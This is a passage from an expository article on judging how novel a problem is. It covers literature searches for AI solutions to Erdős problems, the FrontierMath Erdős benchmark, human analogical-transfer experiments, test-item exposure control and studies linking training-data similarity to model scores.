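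6. Give the bare statement to a language model with web access, in a new conversation, and read the papers it cites.
7. Write to the people whose work is closest.

Searchers can stop if they find a complete earlier solution, but if they find nothing, they need a limit, such as a fixed number of hours or an agreed list of databases and experts to consult.

If two people search separately, they can estimate how many earlier publications they both missed. Suppose they check the same 100 solutions. The first person finds earlier publications for 20 of them and the second for 15, with 12 on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 20, or 60%. If the second person found the same share of all the solutions with earlier publications, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 such solutions. Together the two found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so they both missed about two. The estimate will be too low if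 some papers are hard for everybody to find, like the remark that settled Problem 1043.

Negative results are also worth publishing. Bloom, Tao and others began reporting on the website when a language model search for a solution had found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain a solution.

### Problem 728

The best-documented literature search that found nothing concerns Problem 728. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where 5!, for example, means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. For n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the gap is 2, and 120 × 6 = 720 divides 720 × 2 = 1,440. The AI proof shows that, for infinitely many n, the gap can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n, even when a and b stay well below n.

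*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle on 4 January 2026. The website's wording of the problem was vague, and participants in its forum decided that the proof covered only part of what Erdős had meant. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a Lean proof of the full version. The literature was then searched by KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, but who found none for this one.

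This made an earlier solution less likely but couldn't rule one out. The answer might be a special case of a theorem whose author never mentioned factorials, or it might be in a letter that nobody has scanned. DeepMind's nine candidates give a rough idea of the remaining doubt, since five of them lost their claim to be new. Suppose that 5 in 9 new-looking solutions are already in print, and that a good searcher finds four-fifths of those. Then 1 in 9 is in print but missed, and 4 in 9 are really new. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of an earlier solution is

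(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%.

The 4/5 is invented, and problems vary, so this isn't an estimate for Problem 728. But even after a failed search by someone who finds most old papers, there is a real chance that one exists.

The search for an earlier solution also doesn't measure method distance. The proof uses Kummer's theorem, which says that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. For example, 7 is 111 in base 2, and adding 111 to itself takes three carries, so C(14, 7) = 3,432 is divisible by 2 exactly three times. The proof finds values of m that produce enough carries for every relevant prime.

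Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem in much the same way in a 2015 paper. When forum participants asked him about the AI proof, he replied that a change to his own argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote a note with very similar results, some slightly stronger. According to Sothanaphan, the AI proof differs from the 2015 paper in covering a range that grows with m, where Pomerance's was fixed, and in handling a more complicated divisor. Liu describes Problem 728 as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

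### What the public register counts

Tao started a community wiki to record AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions for which nobody has found earlier literature, those for which someone found it afterwards, and those to problems whose answer people already knew. Only solutions in the first group appear to be new, and an entry has to leave that group if someone finds an earlier paper with the solution.

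Feng and colleagues made a similar list in early 2026, limited to results that language models reached without human help. They counted eight complete solutions and three partial ones, leaving out rediscoveries and solutions found in the literature. But the eight include Problem 281, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as redundant with the literature.

Counting solved problems on a register can also overstate the number of distinct ideas. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved Problems 729 and 401 within five days of Problem 728, and modified versions of the argument for 728 solve both, so the three entries represent roughly one method. Barreto, who was partly responsible for these results, stresses that they all closely follow earlier human arguments. The solution to a fourth, Problem 205, resembles an informal argument that a user had posted in the problem's discussion thread.

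Other totals count different things. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that about 100 problems had moved to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. The website's own total of 483 solved problems out of 1,179 in January 2026 includes all the problems that people solved decades ago.

All these totals omit failures. The Decoder describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems with a success rate of 1 to 2%, where most successes were on the easier problems. DeepMind's study fits this rate, with 13 of 700 (1.9%), but its four new solutions are only 0.6%. The Erdős problems also make up a large part of the published evidence. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics papers, lists 50 open-problem results, and at least 14 concern Erdős problems. The survey presents its list as evidence of the kinds of results people announce and warns against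 using it to count what AI has solved.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Testing every model on a fixed set of problems shows its failures as well as its successes. FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests each model on the same 68 conjectures, which cover 65 of the numbered problems on the Erdős problems website. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades, so they are less likely than obscure problems to have an overlooked solution. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were forgotten ones that needed only a simple change to a well-known technique, with important exceptions such as the unit distance problem.

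The tester can't mark an answer to an unsolved problem by comparing it with a known solution. Two other benchmarks of unsolved problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, mostly ask for something that a program can check, such as a network with certain properties. This excludes most research questions, and 10–40% of the problems in the second benchmark may have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A program checks that the original statement is unchanged and that the proof adds no assumptions. A model that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't translate it into Lean.

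Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. None were solved by the other four models, which were OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. GPT-6 Astra solved five with further attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

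One of the five was Problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers always exceeds some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For the two sets above, the fractions are 8/16 = 0.5 and 7/16 ≈ 0.44. The best earlier construction had reached about 0.22 for large sets. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

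The repeated attempts give a little evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra was recalling memorised proofs. It disproved Problem 74 six times, and at first glance Adamczewski and Bloom see three distinct arguments. Its four proofs of Problem 126 also seem to include three arguments. A model that had memorised a single proof would more likely have repeated it, although GPT-6 Astra's two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same.

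Choosing well-studied problems doesn't guarantee method distance, since some of the 68 may still be solvable with the kind of small tweak that Adamczewski and Bloom warn about. The disproof of Problem 74, for instance, is elementary. It concerns networks that can almost be divided into two groups with no links within either group. The argument removes a few links at a time until the network can be divided this way, then puts them back, using a third group to repair the conflicts. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions, but he calls them placeholders until experts have studied the proofs in detail.

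Once somebody solves an unsolved problem, later models may train on the solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes leaving out any problem solved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but shortens the test, and the remaining problems are probably the harder ones.

### Judging originality one result at a time

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the release. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

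A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but not where its ideas came from. Leech and colleagues therefore discuss individual results one by one, with separate notes on significance, formal proof, originality, later use and practical value. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the line at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Nobody had previously excluded any strip of fixed width. (By Liu's account, a proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude.)

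Leech and colleagues call the significance of the 7/8 result unprecedented if true, but under originality they quote the verdict "nothing much". The paper claiming the result contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. His comment is compatible with the "nothing much" verdict because he was describing how unexpected the result was, while the verdict concerns the methods used.

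Another of the model's proofs concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no such algorithm exists for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend this result to fractions by finding a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not use such a formula. It also depends on two other new papers in the release, so someone assessing its originality would have to trace the ideas in all three.

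For most of the results, outsiders have little information besides the papers, so they can't check whether a prompt contained a hint or whether the model started from a particular paper. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results.

A literature search cannot find unpublished work. Liu reports that when OpenAI released AI solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work. Only the people who did that work can check whether that happened, which is another reason to write to specialists before calling a result new.

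A useful record for each result would name the closest earlier statement, the closest earlier method, what that method lacked, who searched the literature, and up to what date. For Problem 728, the entry might read: "No earlier solution found by 27 January 2026, after a search by KoishiChan. Closest method: Pomerance, 2015. Added: a growing range and a more complicated divisor." Anyone who later finds an older paper can correct the first sentence without reassessing the rest.

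## Measuring novelty for human solvers

Nobody has a complete record of what a person has read, practised or been taught. To measure how new a problem is to someone, a tester has to reconstruct their exposure from partial records, ask them about it, or control a small part of it in a laboratory.

### Recording what a person has met

Syllabuses are the easiest records to get. *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy* (Novick and Holyoak, 1991) used students' mathematics courses as such a record. In one experiment, 55% of the students had taken at least a semester of calculus, and 17% had not reached pre-calculus. The test problems needed only arithmetic, so most students had probably met every part of the solution, but not the procedure that combined the parts. However, a syllabus lists topics rather than individual problems, and it leaves out what a student learned from a tutor or has forgotten.

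Problem books give more detail. If a contestant has worked from five books, a tester can search them for similar problems just as an auditor searches a model's corpus. The difficulty is that people don't read everything they own. To estimate how much they read, the tester can mix 50 problems from the books with 50 new ones of the same kind and ask which ones the contestant remembers. Suppose the contestant claims to remember 30 of the real ones and 5 of the new ones. If 10% is the rate of false memories, the share they really remember is

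(0.60 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.56.

This is probably less than the share they read, because people forget problems but keep the methods.

Practice websites such as Codeforces record which problems a user attempted, when, and whether the solution worked. They don't record problems the user only read, or solved elsewhere. A long record is also weak evidence of what the user learned. Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, cite a study of students who had each solved about 1,000 mechanics problems. The study found no correlation between the students' problem-solving ability and their understanding of concepts such as force.

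Asking solvers whether a problem is new to them takes little effort, but testers should ask after the test, since the question itself can be a hint. Solvers also don't always know what helped them. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution is to attach a weight to one string and swing it. When the experimenter brushed against a string as if by accident, many people found the solution, but few of them reported using the hint.

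In a laboratory, the tester can teach people one problem and then test them on another. The tester then controls what they learned and when, and a control group that skips the lesson shows how many people can solve the test problem without it. But the lesson usually lasts minutes, while real exposure builds up over years. Some people also learn nothing from the lesson. Novick and Holyoak analysed 75 students and excluded another 13 whose answers showed that they hadn't understood the solution they had just studied.

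### River crossings and rays

*Transfer* means using a learned solution on a new problem. Reed, Ernst and Banerji (1974) studied it with two old puzzles. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on a bank that has any missionaries. In the other, three married couples must cross in the same boat, and no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there.

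Any solution for the couples also works for the missionaries, with husbands as missionaries and wives as cannibals. If wives outnumber husbands on a bank, at least one wife is without her own husband, so the couples' rule prevents this. A solution for the missionaries may not work for the couples, because two missionaries are safe with any two cannibals, but two husbands can't be with one of their own wives and the third man's wife. The missionaries puzzle therefore has no method distance from the couples puzzle, but the couples puzzle has some from the missionaries puzzle.

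Solving one puzzle measurably helped students with the other only if they had started with the couples puzzle and the researchers had explained how the characters corresponded. Most students said they made little or no use of the first puzzle. An expert comparing the solutions wouldn't have called the missionaries puzzle new, but it was practically new to most of these students.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak ran the best-known experiments on transfer, starting in 1980. They used the *radiation problem*, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, and weak rays would destroy neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads to it but a small group would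 not, so the general sends small groups down different roads at the same time.

| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 10 | 0% |
| The story in front of them, with advice to use it | 10 | 100% |
| Three stories in memory, with a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| Three stories in memory, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| One story in memory, no hint | 17 | 41% |
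| The same 17 students after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The groups were small, but the hint had a large effect. This was not due to better memory, since the students with three stories recalled an average of 32 of the 43 statements in the general's story if they were in the hint group and 34 if they weren't. Twelve of the 15 without a hint said that using the stories hadn't occurred to them. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly.

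Pedone and colleagues (2001) summarise the experiments of 1980 and 1983. About 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% found it when given a story that looked very different from the problem, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus conclude that the people who needed the hint had stored the story but failed to access it.

A tester can also use a hint to find out why someone got a problem wrong. If the person fails, then succeeds after a reminder to think about last week's lesson, they had the method but didn't see that it applied. If they still fail, they may never have learned it, or may be unable to adapt it. The tester again needs a control group that retries without the reminder, because some people would succeed on a second attempt anyway.

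People who understood the earlier problems better were also more likely to solve the new one. In an experiment in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), people read two stories with the same underlying solution and described how they were alike. Chi and VanLehn report that 91% of those who described the shared idea well solved the new problem without a hint, compared with 30% of those who described it poorly. Describing the idea well may have helped, but people who can do so may also be better problem solvers in general.

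Removing the need for a hint takes a lot of teaching. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) got reliable transfer to a very different-looking problem by giving people three examples and detailed questions about how the examples compared. Even so, only about half the people in one of their experiments solved the new problem.

### Adapting a solution

Knowing which earlier problem to use may not be enough to solve a new one. In Novick and Holyoak's experiment, students first studied a problem about the number of plants in a garden. The number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10, 4 or 5, and no remainder when divided by 6. The smallest number divisible by 10, 4 and 5 is 20, so the solver adds 2 to multiples of 20. The first result, 22, isn't divisible by 6, but the second, 42, is.

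The test problem was about a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. The number of members leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, 8 or 3, and no remainder when divided by 5. To meet the first condition, the number must now be one more than a multiple of 24, which gives a list starting with 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. The answer is 145, because 25 is too small and the four numbers after it aren't divisible by 5.

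Novick and Holyoak gave some students no hint that the garden problem was relevant. They told the other three groups that it was, and also told one of these which ideas corresponded and another which numbers did. They found that students could match the two problems correctly and still fail to transfer the procedure, and that adapting it was a major source of difficulty. This supports counting adaptation as part of method distance, as with the First Proof problem on operator algebras.

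To measure the effect of exposure, a tester should record the solver's method as well as the answer, because scores alone can hide transfer. Novick and Holyoak describe an earlier experiment in which some students learned algebra formulas before solving physics problems that the same formulas could solve. The trained students were hardly more accurate than untrained students, who had other ways to find the answers. But 72% of the trained students used the formulas, and none of the untrained students did.

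### How the solver sees the problem

These experiments measure distance as the experimenter sees it, but solvers may see the problems differently. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The two groups made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but sorted the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put two problems about rotating discs in the same pile. Six of the PhD students paired two problems that looked different but could both be solved using conservation of energy.

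The researchers then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the relevant physical laws varied separately. One pair was identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems by objects, such as springs and inclined planes. A professor sorted all but one of the problems by the law the researchers had intended. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by law but kept some piles separate because the objects differed.

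The groups were very small, and the second experiment is reported mainly through individual participants. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, say that attempts to repeat the study often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, also got results that contrast with the original study's. The division between experts and novices isn't absolute either. In Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre's *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, experts relied mainly on underlying principles, but a misleading surface similarity still made their judgments worse.

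Novick (1988) linked these differences to transfer, using scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college-admissions test, as a measure of expertise. When two problems shared a method but not a setting, students with high scores were more likely to transfer the method without prompting. When the problems only looked alike, students with lower scores were more likely to apply the wrong method. How new a problem is can therefore depend on the solver's expertise as well as on which problems they have seen before.

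Expertise can also mislead people. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) tested whether knowledge of a field can keep people searching in the wrong place, using *remote associates* puzzles, which ask for a word that goes with three others. Given "plate", "broken" and "shot", for example, a baseball fan may keep thinking of home plate and miss the answer, "glass".

A tester can measure how each solver sees a set of problems by asking the solver to sort them. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes two experiments by Menendez (2026) in which people watched a video about how ladybugs change form as they grow. They also arranged pictures of animals on a screen by similarity. The closer a person had placed an animal to the ladybug, the more likely they were to say that it changes form too. People grouped some animals differently than a biologist would, such as by putting snakes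 with worms.

For mathematics, a tester could ask people to sort problems by solution method and use the distances between piles. In Menendez's second experiment, people sorted the pictures after the lesson, so the lesson could have changed how they saw the animals. Sorting before the lesson avoids this, but it can draw people's attention to similarities they would otherwise miss.

### Nine kinds of near and far

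Researchers often call transfer "near" or "far" without agreeing on what the words mean. According to Dinsmore and colleagues (2014), a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009 found that many gave no conceptual definition of transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) replaces the single near-far scale with nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for how the setting changes. The table applies them to the radiation experiment with three stories and no hint.

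| Dimension | What it describes | The radiation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A principle: divide a force and let it converge |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Approach |
| Memory demands | Whether the solver must recall and recognise the method or only carry it out | Recall it, recognise it and carry it out |
| Knowledge domain | How different the subjects are | Far: war and medicine |
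| Physical context | Whether the place changes | Near: the same session |
| Temporal context | How much time passes | Near: less than an hour or so |
| Functional context | Whether the purpose changes | Fairly near: a memory task, then a problem, both academic |
| Social context | Whether people work alone or together | Near: alone both times |
| Modality | Whether the form changes, such as from writing to speech | Near: written both times |

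This famous example of far transfer is clearly far in only one of the six aspects of the setting. The hint raised success from 20% to 92%, although it changed none of the six and reduced only the memory demands. If a student first read the general's story at school and met the radiation problem years later at work, the distances in time, place and purpose would be greater, even with the same texts.

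The nine dimensions don't combine into a single distance, because nobody has established how much a change of subject counts compared with, say, a year's delay. Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Their scheme is more useful as a checklist, since a tester who changes only the subject can't tell whether the same students would cope with a new place or a long delay.

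### What professional test-makers do

Examination boards can't investigate every candidate's past, so they control exposure to the questions. This is especially important for *adaptive tests*, in which a computer chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. If the computer always chooses the most informative question, it uses a few questions far too often, and candidates can pass them on. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the computer version of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. They reconstructed many of its questions from memory, and the GRE's maker temporarily suspended computer testing.

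Sympson and Hetter (1985) proposed a common remedy. After the computer selects an item, it gives the item only with a certain probability and otherwise chooses another. The *exposure rate*, the share of candidates who see the item, is then

exposure rate = chance of selection × chance of use after selection.

If the computer would select an item for 50% of candidates and the limit is 20%, the probability of using the item once selected must be 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. In practice, the test-maker finds these probabilities through repeated simulations, because holding back one item causes others to be used more often.

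If two candidates' items are selected independently, the expected number they share is the sum of the squared exposure rates. Suppose each test has 40 items from a bank of 400. If the computer uses all 400 equally, each has a rate of 0.1 and two candidates share 400 × 0.1² = 4 items on average. If it uses only 80 of them equally, each of those has a rate of 0.5 and the candidates share 80 × 0.5² = 20. Test-makers also watch for items that become easier over the years while others don't, because the answers may have leaked.

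None of this deals with different items that have the same solution. Test-makers use the term *enemy items* for two questions that shouldn't be in the same test because one gives away the other's answer or they test nearly the same thing. The handshake and tournament questions would qualify. Olympiad committees can rely on experts' memories for a handful of problems, but a bank of 2,000 items has 1,999,000 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, reading them all would take more than 5,500 hours.

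Test-makers therefore use software to draw up a shortlist. Older programs compare words, while newer ones use embeddings from language models. They make the same errors as a search of training data, but false matches do less harm. An examination board loses little by keeping too many pairs apart, while a developer who deletes every flagged problem loses useful training data. Even at the precision of Xin's 0.80 cosine rule, a person would read only about six pairs for every true match. A language-model judge could shorten the list further, but a board would first have to test it on the board's own items.

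Test-makers can use candidates' answers to find similar items without reading them. For each candidate and item, they estimate the chance of a correct answer from the candidate's overall ability, then subtract it from the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A candidate with a 70% chance on the handshake question and a 60% chance on the tournament question gets +0.3 and +0.4 if both answers are right, or −0.7 and −0.6 if both are wrong. Yen's Q3 statistic (1984) is the correlation between these differences across all candidates. A clearly positive value means that the two items share something besides general ability, and this may be a method. It can also come from a shared diagram, or from two hard questions at the end of a test that slow candidates never reach.

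Coaching studies measure how much practice on similar items raises scores. Derek Briggs's 2009 review for the National Association for College Admission Counseling put the effect of SAT coaching at about 10 to 20 points in mathematics and 5 to 10 in critical reading, on scales from 200 to 800. Most of these studies compare students who chose coaching with students who didn't. The coached students may be more motivated or have richer parents. Researchers adjust for earlier scores and family background, but this may not remove every difference.

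A small coaching effect means only that extra practice added little. The items may still be familiar to uncoached students, who have usually practised at school. Larger effects can identify item types on which scores depend on familiarity. In the early 1980s, the makers of the GRE dropped two types of analytical question after research showed that brief preparation raised scores on them.

### Comparing people with models

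Suppose a contestant has read a shelf of problem books and a model has been trained on much of the web. An employer who wants to know which can solve more problems of a certain kind can give both the same problems and count the correct answers. For the employer, the model's greater exposure is part of what makes it useful. A researcher who wants to compare how well they solve unfamiliar problems needs to know how different each problem is from what each solver has already seen.

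One approach is to search the contestant's books and the model's corpus separately, then group the items by what each search finds. These invented results are for 100 items in each group:

| Items | Model | Contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Close match in both solvers' exposure | 96% | 85% |
| Close match in the model's exposure only | 88% | 45% |
| No close match found for either | 35% | 56% |
| All 300 | 73% | 62% |

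The model has the higher total, but the contestant does better on the items that seem new to both. The researcher should compare scores across each row, not down a column, because the groups may differ in difficulty. Some items may also be familiar only to the contestant, for instance from a coach's unpublished notes. If the model's corpus is secret, the researcher has to search a substitute corpus, and the "no close match" group will contain some items that the model has seen.

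How new a problem is to a solver can also change over time. A model tested after a contest, as GPT-5 was on the 2025 IMO, may have trained on the solutions, while the contestants saw the problems for the first time during the contest. A fair comparison requires testing the model at the same time as the contestants or giving both new problems.

The results also depend on who takes the test. A random group of adults may not know the mathematics the problems require, while olympiad medallists may have practised similar problems for years. Researchers should describe each person's training and report results separately by amount of practice. They should also give people and models the same time, tools and number of attempts, or report the differences. A person with only pencil and paper, for example, has less material to draw on than a model that can search the web.

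Researchers can also reduce the difference in exposure by teaching both solvers what they need. They might provide the same short text with the relevant definitions and several worked examples, only one of which helps with the test problem. Neither solver then needs to know the method beforehand, although one may still have practised it much more. Using invented rules also reduces the difference, provided that the ideas behind them aren't familiar to only one of the solvers.

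The researcher can then use the hint from the radiation experiments to separate failures to notice the relevant example from failures with other causes. Half of the people, and half of the model's fresh runs, get a note saying which example is relevant. If the note raises the people's success rate from 30% to 80% but the model's only from 60% to 65%, the people's main difficulty was noticing the connection. The model's remaining failures must mostly have another cause, such as trouble adapting the solution.

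## Testing whether scores fall as distance grows

A measure of distance is useful only if it predicts something, such as which items a solver will get wrong. A tester can check this by sorting items by distance and comparing the scores. This works with existing models, but near and far items may also differ in other ways. The tester can instead add near copies of some items to a model's training data and see how much its scores on those items rise. If the tester picks the items at random, any other differences between them and the rest are due to chance. But this method requires training models, usually small ones.

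### Passages that drift from the training text

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a tester can measure how much a passage differs from the version a model trained on. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, took passages from six sets of reading questions and collected other versions of them from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping the questions the same. For each version, they used embeddings to find the closest text under the same article title in a model's training data. They then sorted the versions into ten groups by similarity to that text and compared scores across the groups for eight open-data models with about 1 to 13 billion weights.

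Scores generally fell as similarity fell. The largest reported drop was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 scored 71.1% in the most similar group and 12.5% in the least similar. The pattern held with three other embedding models, and when the tested models reasoned step by step. Doctoral students also answered samples from every group in four of the sets, but their accuracy did not consistently fall, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable.

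A score of 12.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below what guessing would give. This is partly because Wu and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer without the passage, which was 49% of BoolQ for this model. On the remaining questions, a model that ignores the passage and repeats its unaided answer scores close to zero. Responding "unanswerable" also counted as wrong. The model may therefore have scored low because it repeated its unaided answer or responded "unanswerable" when the passage looked unfamiliar.

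Scores fell less steeply on HotpotQA, where the solver has to combine facts from several articles. They dropped by about 2.4 percentage points for each 0.1 decrease in similarity, compared with 6.7 on BoolQ and 8.4 on SQuAD 2.0, which mostly asks for a phrase from the passage. Wu and colleagues suggest that edited text may prompt broader reasoning on the harder tasks, but they did not test this.

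The passages differed only in surface distance, since the question and the information needed to answer it stayed the same. The result is therefore evidence that surface distance can lower the scores of small models. It's not conclusive, because heavily edited passages may also be messier, and messy text could confuse a small model more than a doctoral student. One check would be to test a model trained on the edited versions. If familiarity explains the fall, that model should do better on them than on the originals.

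### When near items are also easier

Difficulty can create a fall in scores even if distance has no effect. Suppose that a model gets 90% of easy items and 40% of hard items right, however near or far they are. If most of the near items are easy and most of the far ones are hard, the scores look like this:

| Items | Easy | Hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 near items | 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% |
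| 100 far items | 20 | 80 | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% |

The score falls by 30 points even though distance has no effect. Real benchmarks can have the same imbalance. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's corpus. This is unsurprising, since easy problems tend to use a few standard algorithms that also appear in many other exercises.

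The simplest remedy is *matching*, or comparing near and far items of equal difficulty. In the example, near and far scores would both be 90% on easy items and 40% on hard ones. The tester needs a difficulty rating that doesn't come from the model, because an item is easy for a model that has seen the answer. Ratings from human contestants are better, but matching on them can remove part of the effect of distance, because novelty can itself make an item hard. Jäder's circle task, for example, was hard for many students because they had to combine familiar ideas in a new way.

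A second model trained on different data can replace the difficulty rating. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two collections of training text, The Stack and the Pile, for programs like the official solutions to MBPP exercises, comparing both characters and program structure. StarCoderBase, which was trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the exercises in the tenth with the closest matches and 22% in the tenth with the most distant ones.

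To test whether the near exercises were just easier, the paper looked at the 104 exercises with a perfect match in The Stack. Only two of these also had a perfect match in the Pile, the training data of another model, CodeGen-NL. That model's score on the other 396 exercises can be calculated from its overall score of 19.6%.

| Model | Exercises with a match in The Stack | Other exercises |
|---|---|---|
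| StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL, trained on the Pile | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The exercises that were much easier for StarCoderBase were harder than average for CodeGen-NL, so difficulty is a poor explanation for StarCoderBase's advantage. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 exercises with a match in the Pile also have one in The Stack, so neither model can serve as an unexposed comparison.

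Exposure to a solution didn't guarantee success either. One exercise is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. Programs similar to the solution appeared at least ten times in The Stack, but StarCoderBase wrote a program that added up all the whole numbers below n. The search for similar programs didn't compare task descriptions, and a model may not connect a program in its training data with a new description of the task.

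### Separating difficulty from exposure by regression

When there are too few items to match, a tester can estimate both effects at once with a *regression*, a formula fitted to all the results. If p is the chance of success, the formula can be

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × exposure

The *odds* of success are p/(1 − p). If difficulty stays the same, each extra unit of exposure multiplies the odds by e^c, the *odds ratio*. A ratio of 1 means exposure makes no difference.

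Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, applied this to GPT-4's programs for more than 8,000 Codeforces problems. They used the site's difficulty ratings and measured exposure by how often public GitHub code mentioned a problem. The odds ratio for each unit of the logarithm of the number of mentions was 1.045 for problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff in September 2021 and 1.000 for later problems.

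If frequently mentioned problems were easier in some way that the ratings missed, GPT-4 should also have done better on those from after the cutoff. It didn't, which suggests that the earlier advantage came from training. But the effect is small. With an odds ratio of 1.045, a one-unit increase raises a 50% chance of success to only 51.1%, and a five-unit increase raises it to about 55%.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because the regression treats each test of a program as a separate trial. Some problems have more than 500 tests, and a program that passes one will often pass the others, so 500 tests contain much less information than 500 independent problems. Counting mentions by name also misses semantic duplicates, so the study can't show how much those duplicates helped.

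### Changing the form of a task

A tester can control for difficulty by giving the same task in several forms. In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) asked a model trained mostly on English to decide whether a post came from a forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. The model's score was highest in English and fell steadily as the researchers translated more of each post into another language.

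The researchers then asked the model whether each post was written before or after noon. The posts were just as close to the training data as before, but the model did no better than chance. Similar text therefore doesn't make a task easy if the text doesn't contain the answer.

Similarity to training data also failed to predict scores across the tasks of BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests. Yauney and colleagues calculated 30 correlations between similarity and scores, using several similarity measures and models. None was statistically significant after they corrected for making 30 comparisons. Within a task, the items a model answered correctly were no closer to its training data than the ones it got wrong. The similarity measures also did not agree with one another.

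Distance may still matter despite these results. The strongest correlation was −0.67, between a model's scores and how much a task's word pairs differed from the training text. It was in the expected direction, and a study with more tasks might have confirmed it. The measures also compared wording, topic and predictability rather than methods, so they can easily miss a few texts that reveal the method among many that merely share a problem's subject.

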